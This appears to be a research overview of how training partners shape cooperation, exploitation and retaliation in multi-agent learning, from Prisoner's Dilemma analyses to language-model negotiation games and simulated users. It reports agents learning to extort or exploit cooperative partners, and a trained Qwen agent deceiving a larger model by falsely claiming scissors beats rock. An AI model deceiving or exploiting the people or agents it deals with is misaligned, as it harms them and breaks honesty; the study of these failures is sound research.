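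Diversity also means that the agent has to find out which kind of partner it has, and no training method can remove the failures this causes. Suppose a partner always pulls the same one of n levers, each equally likely, and the focal agent learns only whether the levers matched. Trying them one after another takes (n − 1)/2 failed rounds on average, which is half a round with two levers and 3.5 with eight. If the agent could see which lever its partner pulled, it would fail at most once. Preparing for more kinds of partner therefore does little harm when partners quickly reveal what they are doing or when the episode is long, but much more when the agent has to experiment to find out. A developer who knows which convention users will follow should train the agent to use it from the start rather than search for it.

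A partner's skill also affects what the agent practises. Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a beginner with frozen teammates saved after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 episodes. Team reward was highest with the least skilled teammate, but the beginner delivered almost no soup. With the medium-skilled teammate, team reward was similar by the end of training and the beginner made the most deliveries. The paper describes the beginner in the first case as lazy, although individual reward counted only deliveries and the beginner may have helped in other ways.

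Very capable partners can cause trouble too. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch with a competent human clone often let the clone do the work. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, they therefore trained the agent in self-play first and introduced the clone gradually. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, because there the agent earned nothing unless it did its share. With a bad partner, however, an agent in that kitchen gets little or no reward.

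### Varied partners or varied kitchens

Some of the apparent benefit of diverse partners may come from the range of situations they create rather than the conventions they follow. In addition to ordinary training, *OvercookedV2* (2025) trained agents on states they might encounter with unknown partners. This removed much of the difficulty of working with such partners, and the paper concludes that agents fail in the original kitchens largely because they meet unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely in 2019. It would also account for much of the value of checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play, since clumsy partners leave onions and plates where experts never would. The new version of the game makes coordination itself harder by giving cooks different information and adding chance events.

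If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varied kitchens should help as much as varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents in self-play across kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ floor plans. In cross-play, these agents did better than agents trained with varied partners.

However, agents trained on varied kitchens can still develop private conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained a population this way and tested its members in Counter Circuit. When standing below the right-hand pot holding an onion, some preferred to move left, while others went for the pot. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained only on varied layouts did well with familiar partners in new layouts. With unfamiliar partners, they earned about half as much as agents trained on both varied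 layouts and varied partners.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the combined method with 73 people in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. It achieved the highest team scores in both, and people found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the five methods it was compared with had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

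## How the pool shapes behaviour when interests conflict

In a mixed-motive game, the focal agent often gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, unlike in a shared-goal task, where both receive the same reward. Whether it learns to exploit its partners during training depends largely on how many of them retaliate. This is easiest to see in the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cooperative partners can train a defector

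Suppose a share p of the pool always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, so no partner ever defects first. As before, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Defecting in the last round gains a point with any partner, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. That leaves four plans worth considering:

| Focal agent's moves | With always-cooperate | With tit-for-tat | Average over the pool |
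|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 14 | 10 | 10 + 4p |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | 14 | 10 | 10 + 4p |
| Defect, defect, defect | 15 | 7 | 7 + 8p |

Constant defection beats cooperating twice when 7 + 8p > 13, that is, when p > 3/4. The two plans in the middle earn 10 + 4p, which is exactly halfway between 13 and 7 + 8p, so they never beat both of the others. Adapting to the partner doesn't help either, because an agent that opens with a defection learns in round two whether its partner retaliates, when only the last round is left and defecting is best with any partner.

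Defecting one round earlier gains 1 point immediately but loses 4 points in the next round if the partner plays tit-for-tat, which has probability 1 − p. The expected loss is 4(1 − p), which is less than the 1-point gain when p exceeds 3/4.

A pool of partners who never defect first can therefore train an agent that always defects. The change in behaviour is abrupt, although the agent gains little from it. At p = 0.8, switching from cooperating twice to always defecting raises the agent's average score from 13 points to 13.4 but lowers its partners' average from 8 to 0.4.

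### Longer games

With more rounds, the agent has time to use what it learns about its partner. In a game of T rounds, cooperating until the last round earns 4T + 1 with either partner. The agent could instead use the test from the five-round example, defecting first, cooperating in round two, and then exploiting only partners that did not retaliate. This earns 5T − 1 with always-cooperate and 4T − 2 with tit-for-tat, so it earns more on average when p > 3/(T + 1).

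A longer game thus makes unconditional cooperators easier to exploit, because a single test costs little and the agent can profit from the answer for many rounds. The result depends on tit-for-tat being quick to forgive. Suppose the retaliating partners never cooperate again after one defection. A test then ends cooperation for good. Constant defection earns 5T with always-cooperate and T + 4 with an unforgiving partner, and its average exceeds 4T + 1 only when p > 3/4, however long the game is. This table gives the share of always-cooperate above which exploitation pays:

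| Rounds | Other partners play tit-for-tat | Other partners never forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 27% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

In many studies, the game has no fixed last round. After each round it continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2023) uses δ = 0.95, which gives an average of 20 rounds. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) uses a discount factor to represent the chance that the game ends. A discount factor is the number a learning algorithm multiplies a reward by for each step of delay. A low δ can therefore stand for a short game or for an impatient agent.

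If the retaliating partners never forgive, cooperation pays when

4δ(1 − p) > 1.

Cooperation is the better choice for the agent only if the share of partners who retaliate, multiplied by the chance of another round (δ), exceeds 1/4. At δ = 0.95, at least 26% of partners must retaliate. At δ = 0.5, half must, and below δ = 0.25 defecting is better even if all of them retaliate. The same condition holds with tit-for-tat partners if the agent cannot adjust to the partner it has. At δ = 0.95, an agent that can adjust will test its partners once about 13% of them always cooperate. A higher δ therefore makes it more valuable both to keep reciprocators cooperating and to find out which partners are not reciprocators.

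Real partners may fall between these types. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) analyses long games between players who respond, with some randomness, to each other's last move. It defines a player's degree of reciprocity as its probability of cooperating after the other cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the other defects. Tit-for-tat scores 1, while always-cooperate and always-defect both score 0. If each act of cooperation takes c from a player's payoff and adds b to its partner's, then cooperating more increases the player's overall payoff only when the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b.

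In the payoffs above, c = 1 and b = 4, so the threshold is 1/4. A pool with a share p of always-cooperate has an average degree of reciprocity of 1 − p, which equals the threshold when p = 3/4, as before. A single partner that always returns cooperation but forgives more than three in four defections would also train an agent to defect.

Two of Leibo and colleagues' test scenarios show the same contrast in a larger game, where players walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" resources before they meet. In one, some background players always cooperate, and a group of focal agents does well by defecting on them, as long as it can tell them apart from its own members and doesn't defect on those too. In the other, background players cooperate at first but, once provoked, try to defect for the rest of the episode. The best plan there is probably to cooperate until near the end of the 1,000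 steps.

Training against a large pool can at least produce strong players. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against those same opponents. This is good evidence that training can find effective responses to a known pool, but weaker evidence of how well those responses work against unfamiliar opponents.

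### Training with scripts and other learners

The partners discussed so far had fixed policies, but Weis and colleagues studied what happens when some partners also learn. Two selfish learners trained only with each other usually end up defecting. While both mostly defect, neither has much to gain from cooperating.

Their game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the reciprocity threshold is 1/2. A perfect reasoner would defect near a known last round, but Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

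Each learner plays half its episodes with another learner and half with a random script, and has to work out which it is facing. A script consists of five cooperation probabilities of the kind Murase and Baek use, each drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The learners are recurrent networks with 128 memory units, which Weis and colleagues trained with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes actions more probable when they lead to better results than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that turn out well. It then plays real games, adds them to its data and trains the network again.

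The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. When they were told whom they were facing, through either a script's exact probabilities or a signal that marked another learner, they defected against each other instead. They also ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the scripts, so that learners met only learners. The results cover ten runs with different random seeds.

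The extra information left the agents worse off, probably because a label lets an agent keep one policy for scripts and another for learners. What it learns from the scripts then no longer affects how it treats other learners, so the learners end up as they would without any scripts.

The random scripts probably don't reward cooperation on average. Using the same ratio of cost to benefit, Wolfe and Plotkin analysed random partners who respond only to the other player's last move. Against such a pool, raising either of an agent's cooperation probabilities always lowers its average payoff. Only one in eight of these partners has a degree of reciprocity above 1/2. The scripts of Weis and colleagues are somewhat more varied because they also respond to their own last move, but an agent that treated them all alike would probably still learn to defect.

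### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on a strategy called extortion. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force an unfair relation between the two players' scores. If the other player adapts to raise its own score, its best response is to accept the extortion.

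Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, a partner that always cooperates earns 3/7 points a round (about 0.43), a third of the extorter's 9/7 (about 1.29). If the partner always defects, it soon earns nothing, so it does best to cooperate despite the unfair split. The extorter's degree of reciprocity is 5/7, which is above the threshold of 1/2 needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

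Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against scripts. It learned to recognise the script it was facing and to move towards the best response within the episode, without any change to its parameters.

This ability to adapt makes the agent vulnerable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this agent learned to extort it. The extorter earned about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for steady mutual cooperation. With PPI, it still earned more than its opponent.

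Next they trained two extorters against each other. Two copies of the 5/7 strategy would do badly if neither changed, because once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. But each faces a partner whose degree of reciprocity is above 1/2, so each would gain by cooperating more. In the experiment, the two extorters drew each other towards cooperation during an episode, and the parameter updates strengthened this tendency from one episode to the next.

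Mixed training combines these pressures. The scripts keep the agents adaptive, which gives other learners a reason to try extortion, and attempts at mutual extortion end in cooperation. Weis and colleagues saw signs of this within single episodes partway through mixed training, before the agents had settled on cooperation. Both kinds of learner began by trying to extort the other, and cooperation then increased. When the learners recognised a script that did not behave much like tit-for-tat, they mostly defected. The training therefore produced agents that cooperate when they benefit from it, which is a narrower result than cooperating with everyone.

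The evidence for the mechanism is stronger for PPI than for A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The staged experiments show that each step can happen in isolation, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that mixed training always follows the same path.

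### Agents that learn how others learn

The idea grew out of work by some of the same researchers, *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes naive learners from learning-aware agents. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of episodes to raise its own return, ignoring that others are learning too. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of episodes, in which its partner may be changing, and is trained on its total reward across the series. It can therefore benefit from giving up reward now if this teaches its partner to cooperate later.

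They first studied simple policies with five cooperation probabilities, for which they could calculate the expected returns exactly. They found the following:

| Training partners | What learning-aware agents learn |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | To extort them |
| Another learning-aware agent, after practice with naive learners | To cooperate |
| Both naive and learning-aware agents | To cooperate with other learning-aware agents |
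| Learning-aware agents only | To defect |

The extortion policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula, in which a player never cooperates after mutual defection. Randomly chosen policies did not fit it.

The naive learners give a defector a reason to change. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a naive partner has cooperated, because the partner then learns that cooperation brings a reward. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium (a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy), and agents that started out defecting learned to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in this mixture either, because slightly different policies can teach naive partners faster, but the agents that moved away from it still cooperated fully with each other.

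Meulemans and colleagues then repeated the test with recurrent networks, using series of 20 episodes with ten rounds each. Three quarters of the partners in the mixed pool were naive. The networks extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, even though they received no labels identifying their partners. The result depended on the learning algorithm. Two simpler ways of calculating the updates gave too much weight to reward in the current episode relative to later ones, and agents trained with them failed to cooperate.

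The same account helps explain an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA; Foerster et al., 2018). A LOLA agent simulates some of its partner's learning steps and adjusts its own policy to do well against the partner that results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learn to cooperate if they simulate only a few steps. The simulated partner then still resembles the real one, so each agent learns both to influence a learner and to deal with another extorter. After many simulated steps, the resemblance is weaker, so both agents learn only to extort and earn little when they play each other.

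Weis and colleagues simplify this approach by removing the separate group of naive learners. An agent that adapts within an episode behaves like a naive learner on a faster timescale, and updates to its parameters let it learn to influence others. One ordinary network can therefore play both roles, provided that training against the pool teaches it to adapt.

### Other ways to make cooperation pay

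Perera and colleagues change the agent's reward instead of its partners. Their method assumes that a future partner will learn the best response to the agent's current policy, and adds a bonus based on how much the agent could earn against that partner.

The bonus can make a difference when playing against the pool doesn't teach an agent to retaliate. Suppose an agent that always cooperates is playing with tit-for-tat. It already gets the full reward from cooperating in every round, so ordinary training gives it no reason to change. But an opponent's best response to its policy is to defect every time, which would leave it with very little. The bonus is higher for tit-for-tat, so the agent has a reason to learn to retaliate before it meets anyone who would exploit it. In tests with varied partners, agents trained this way established and maintained cooperation. The method involves calculating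 best responses repeatedly, which is easy in a game with few possible situations but harder in a larger one.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that cooperation can also come from differences in how fast agents learn. They simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other. Each agent repeatedly made small changes to its strategy that raised its average payoff. The agents could not tell their partners apart, and they began with random probabilities of cooperating after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by half as much as it raised its partner's.

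At first, forgiveness collapsed throughout the population. When all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting, but when their speeds varied, some slow learners still returned cooperation after the fast ones had stopped. These slow learners made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate again. The population eventually settled near generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections.

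Exploitation became possible again once the average agent forgave about half of all defections. A few agents began to defect more, and most of the others became less forgiving in response. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed settled populations in 500 simulations with varied learning speeds and 500 with a single speed. The populations with varied speeds always recovered, and those with a single speed never did. In another test, adding a little randomness to the updates preserved reciprocators in the single-speed population, so varied learning speeds are only one way to preserve them.

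### Untested conditions

Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where every move is clearly cooperative or not. The closest evidence from a larger game comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who used a small two-player version of Clean Up. Players can clean, harvest or "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. Agents trained with their algorithm got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, though these partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When the pool also contained learning-aware agents, those agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less. This suggests that the mechanism can still work when cooperation takes many steps, but the experiment used explicit naive learners and the more specialised algorithm.

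Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on the game alone, not language models. Meulemans, who also worked on the 2026 study, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that developers could reproduce the effect with mixed pools and standard methods such as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for language models. The article incorrectly describes the trained system as a language-model agent. Language models, however, may recognise one another by their writing style or by the name of the product they serve. If this recognition works like the labels in the experiment, it could remove the benefit of a mixed pool.

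Accidental moves can also damage cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examines agents that try to infer their partner's intentions when actions sometimes go wrong. An accidental defection causes only a temporary disturbance if the partner plays tit-for-tat, but when both agents infer intentions, one may mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly recognises the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind, and cooperation can break down for good. Weis and colleagues did not add accidental moves, so it is unclear whether their agents would recover from them.

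The experiments also do not show what would happen if every script in the pool were cooperative. Weis and colleagues drew scripts from the full range of probabilities and reported results only for an equal mixture of scripts and learners. The proposed mechanism suggests that a pool of unconditional cooperators would fail, because the best response to all of them is to defect. The agents would have no reason to become adaptive, and other learners would then have nothing to extort. Adding tit-for-tat players would make it useful to tell partners apart, but would not protect the unconditional cooperators. In a 100-round game with these payoffs, testing a partner is worthwhile once slightly more than 1% of the scripts always cooperate. If all the scripts played tit-for-tat, the agents could score nearly the maximum against them by always cooperating, without learning to retaliate.

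## What agents do not learn from cooperative partners

What holds for a pool of tit-for-tat players holds for any pool of partners who never defect first: training gives the agent no reason to learn to retaliate. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's average return depends only on what it does in situations that occur during training.
2. If no partner ever defects first, the agent never has to respond to an unprovoked defection.
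3. Two policies that differ only in that response therefore earn the same return with every partner in the pool.
4. Training favours neither policy, so the agent's response to a partner that defects first depends on its starting parameters, its earlier training and chance.

The gradient formula given earlier sums one term for each action the agent took after a history it observed, so a history with probability zero contributes nothing. The agent's response to that history can still change, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, but only as a side effect of what the agent learns from other histories.

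Two agents can score the same with cooperative partners but differently against a defector. A steady agent cooperates in every round except the last, whatever its partner does. A guarded agent does the same unless its partner defects first, in which case it defects from then on. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents earn 13 points with always-cooperate and 13 with tit-for-tat. If at most three quarters of the pool always cooperates, no policy does better, so training may produce either agent. Against a constant defector, the guarded agent earns 2 points and the steady agent earns 1.

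The difference grows as the game gets longer. Over 100 rounds with tit-for-tat partners, each agent earns 401 points, the highest possible score. Against a constant defector, the guarded agent earns 99 points and the steady agent still earns only 1.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't distinguish the steady agent from the guarded one if the pool stays the same. Both have the same regret with every partner in the pool and the same worst-case return over the pool. Adding a self-play term doesn't distinguish them either, because two steady agents earn 9 points each in the three-round game, and so do two guarded agents.

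Random exploration can make an agent even easier to exploit. The agent sometimes defects by chance, and a tit-for-tat partner then defects in return. In the three-round game, an agent that defected in the first round ends with 10 points if it cooperates in the second and 7 if it keeps defecting, so it learns to respond to retaliation by cooperating again. If its network treats unprovoked defection like retaliation, the agent will keep cooperating with a constant defector. Partners that never cooperate again after a defection teach the opposite, because the agent ends with 7 points if it keeps defecting and 6 if it cooperates in the second round.

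Any positive share of constant defectors breaks the tie. If they make up a share ε of the pool, the guarded agent's average return is ε points higher over three rounds and 98ε points higher over 100 rounds. With 1% defectors, the difference is 0.01 points out of about 13 over three rounds and 0.98 out of about 400 over 100 rounds. Gradient estimates are noisy, so an agent may need many episodes to learn from such a small difference.

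Tit-for-tat partners that occasionally defect by mistake would not teach an agent to retaliate. If a partner defects by mistake in the first round, the agent scores 9 points in total if it overlooks the defection and 6 if it retaliates. To learn to retaliate, the agent needs practice with partners against whom retaliation earns more points.

### The role of earlier training

Language models complicate this argument because they are trained on text about tit-for-tat, fraud and broken contracts before their first training game. A model may therefore retaliate against a defector even if no partner in the pool ever defected. This is consistent with the argument, because if two behaviours earn the same reward, the one the model already had may survive.

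An agent is less likely to keep a habit that lowers its reward during training. Being ready to retaliate doesn't lower reward when partners never defect, but checking a partner's report takes time even when the report is true. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each check and 20 for acting on a false report. Checking every report then improves its score only if more than 5% of reports are false. With honest partners, every check loses a point, so training will tend to remove the habit. Adding a few liars to the pool would not bring it back if fewer than 5% of reports were false, because checking would still lose points on average.

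### Exploiting and exploitable agents

Cooperative partners can leave an agent with two different faults. It may exploit partners who don't defend themselves, or it may be unable to defend itself. This table shows what four agents earn over 100 rounds:

| Focal agent | Partner: always-cooperate | Partner: tit-for-tat | Partner: always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 500 | 104 | 100 |
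| Steady | 401 | 401 | 1 |
| Tester | 499 | 398 | 2 |
| Guarded | 401 | 401 | 99 |

The tester follows the plan described earlier for longer games. It defects in round one, cooperates in round two, and then exploits only partners that did not retaliate.

Always-defect exploits unconditional cooperators, but no partner can exploit it. The steady agent exploits others only in the last round, but a defector can exploit it throughout. The tester exploits others and can also be exploited. In training, only tit-for-tat players defect in the second round, so the tester mistakes a constant defector for one of them. Yet if between 3% and 99% of the pool always cooperates and the rest plays tit-for-tat, the tester has the highest average return of the four. Training with friendly partners can therefore produce an agent that exploits others and is easy for defectors to exploit.

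### Team rewards in Melting Pot

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found evidence that training for team success can produce exploitable agents. They trained focal agents on each of 21 games by having them play with one another for a billion steps, then tested them in about 85 scenarios that combined a familiar game with background players the agents had never met. The focal agents were the majority in some scenarios, where they had to cope with a few background players, and the minority in others, where they had to adapt to the background players' conventions. A separate test filled every place with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

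Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents with each of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, while prosocial agents received the average of all players' rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower in the test scenarios. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game whose players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, the prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the selfish versions in self-play but scored closer to an agent that acts at random when they played with unfamiliar background players. The researchers concluded that these prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors could exploit them.

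These two games provide better evidence than the overall average, because the prosocial agents had clearly learned to play them. In some other games, the team reward may have made learning harder, since an agent that shares everyone's reward can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, was an important exception, because only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in it.

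### Language models that turn greedy

Later experiments with language models produced both faults. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, which may be worth more to one player than to the other.

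The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. They then split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Players who are honest about their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more each earn 50 points a round on average. If both always ask for everything, they each average 27.5.

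The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own reward while playing against themselves. All of them became greedy in all three games, losing any cooperative habits they had from earlier training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models began with rewards above the greedy level but lost this advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

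When the researchers instead rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' scores, the agents learned to cooperate almost perfectly with each other, averaging 49.9 points. But when paired with greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 points while their partners earned 50.6. A player who honestly asked for all the coins when holding the winning hand, and for none otherwise, would have averaged about 25. The trained cooperators therefore probably gave away coins even when they valued the coins more than their partners did. These agents, which use ordinary language, have the same weakness that Leibo and colleagues described.

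Piche and colleagues also tested whether a larger model's earlier training would protect it from exploitation. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at a low reasoning setting and trained a much smaller Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model, and its lead kept growing. In some games, the Qwen agent held scissors against rock and insisted that scissors beat rock, so it should get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. It used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at a low reasoning setting, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

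GPT-OSS-120B's training data surely included the rules of rock, paper, scissors, so the model had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it. This is good evidence that earlier training does not always make up for what agents don't learn from cooperative partners, but weaker evidence about the most capable models of late 2026, which are far ahead of both models in the experiment. The experiment also doesn't show why GPT-OSS-120B was so trusting, because the researchers did not vary how it was trained.

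### Advantage Alignment

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. It changes how much credit an agent gets for each action. An advantage is the return that followed an action minus the return the agent could have expected beforehand. Ordinary training makes an action more probable if the agent's own advantage is positive. Let Aₜ be the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

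Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aₖ.

The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The effect of that term depends on the signs of its two main parts:

| | The action helps the partner | The action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has been doing well | More probable | Less probable |
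| The agent has been doing badly | Less probable | More probable |

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and only one round has passed. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, the sum is 1.8 and the total credit is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24. Training therefore makes cooperation more likely, even though the agent loses a point by cooperating. If the previous advantage was −2, the total credit is −4.24, and training makes cooperation less likely.

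Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the higher the return it expects from it. The agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's moves lead to. It should raise the partner's return from moves that turned out well for the agent and lower it for moves that turned out badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

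The formula can teach an agent to retaliate only if defections occur in training. Piche and colleagues trained each agent against its current self in half the games and against saved earlier versions in the other half, so it met partners that had not yet settled on cooperation. This table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
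| Summed-reward | Summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

With a partner that always asks for every coin, no agent can average more than 27.5 points. The Advantage Alignment agents came within 1.3 points of that limit, while the summed-reward agents fell 10 points short. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with always-cooperate, and lost only the first round to always-defect. In Trust-and-Split, new agents trained to maximise their own reward against frozen Advantage Alignment agents found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate.

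Agents that were protected against exploitation still exploited others. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points when playing with unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. The method rewards an agent for helping its partner only as a way to influence that partner, so the agent has no incentive to help one that will cooperate anyway.

Training was also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points in self-play. When the researchers applied the same settings to an Olmo 3 model, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, which a developer may not have for agents built by someone else.

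Without the added term, every run turned greedy, even though the agents still got varied practice with earlier versions of themselves. In Split No-Comm, removing only the earlier versions lowered the average from 111.4 to 82.7 points, about what greedy agents earn. Agents in that game therefore needed both the varied practice and the added term.

### One informant who lies

An agent can also be exploited if it trusts false reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this with several Claude models. In each episode, the model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, who each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter. The reports overlap, so the model can catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody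 tells it that a scout might be unreliable.

The researchers compared the models with two simple rules, one that averages all the scouts' reports and one that excludes the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to ideal performance than older ones. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

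Anthropic suggests that models have had little exposure to senders who try to exploit them, because most applications only require them to follow instructions. This fits the argument about unvisited situations, but the test does not show that training is the cause, because the models differ in many ways besides the partners they have met, and catching the liar also takes memory and reasoning. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with honest informants and the other with some liars, and compare them.

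The researchers also report that every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Developers can therefore take only limited reassurance from the fact that a model has read about deception.

Making agents more suspicious in general would not solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents given all the facts were nearly always right. To succeed as a group, agents had to share what only they knew and believe a colleague who disagreed with the majority. An agent trained to distrust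 any report that no other agent confirms might catch more liars but do worse on this test.

### Simulated users who are too helpful

Users are partners too, and developers often train agents with language models that play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes a range of simulated users, from cooperative to vague and emotional. A difficult user usually still wants the agent to succeed, so this research is mostly about unfamiliar behaviour rather than exploitation. But it tests the same idea, that an agent may handle a situation badly if its training partners never create it.

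Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, and had 31 language models play the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People often wrote short messages, expressed annoyance and left out details. Simulated customers tended to give all the information at once and go along with the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

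*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports an even larger gap. Its GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the user, compared with 63.6% with real users. But Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with real users and a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier users.

These comparisons concern testing. To find out how simulated users affect training, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. Some users were language models with instructions to act like a person, in some cases with an added personality such as impatience. Another was a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on messages from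 real users. They then tested every assistant with several simulated users, including one fine-tuned on separate human data that no assistant had met. Language models judged the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-player | Tested with human-data user | Tested with unfamiliar human-data user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
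| Role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Human-data user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

One assistant was trained with the cooperative role-player and another with the human-data user. When tested with the role-player, they scored 88.5 and 88.7 respectively. With the unfamiliar user, their scores were nearly 10 points apart. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Similarly, testing only against a pool of cooperators can't distinguish a guarded agent from a steady one.

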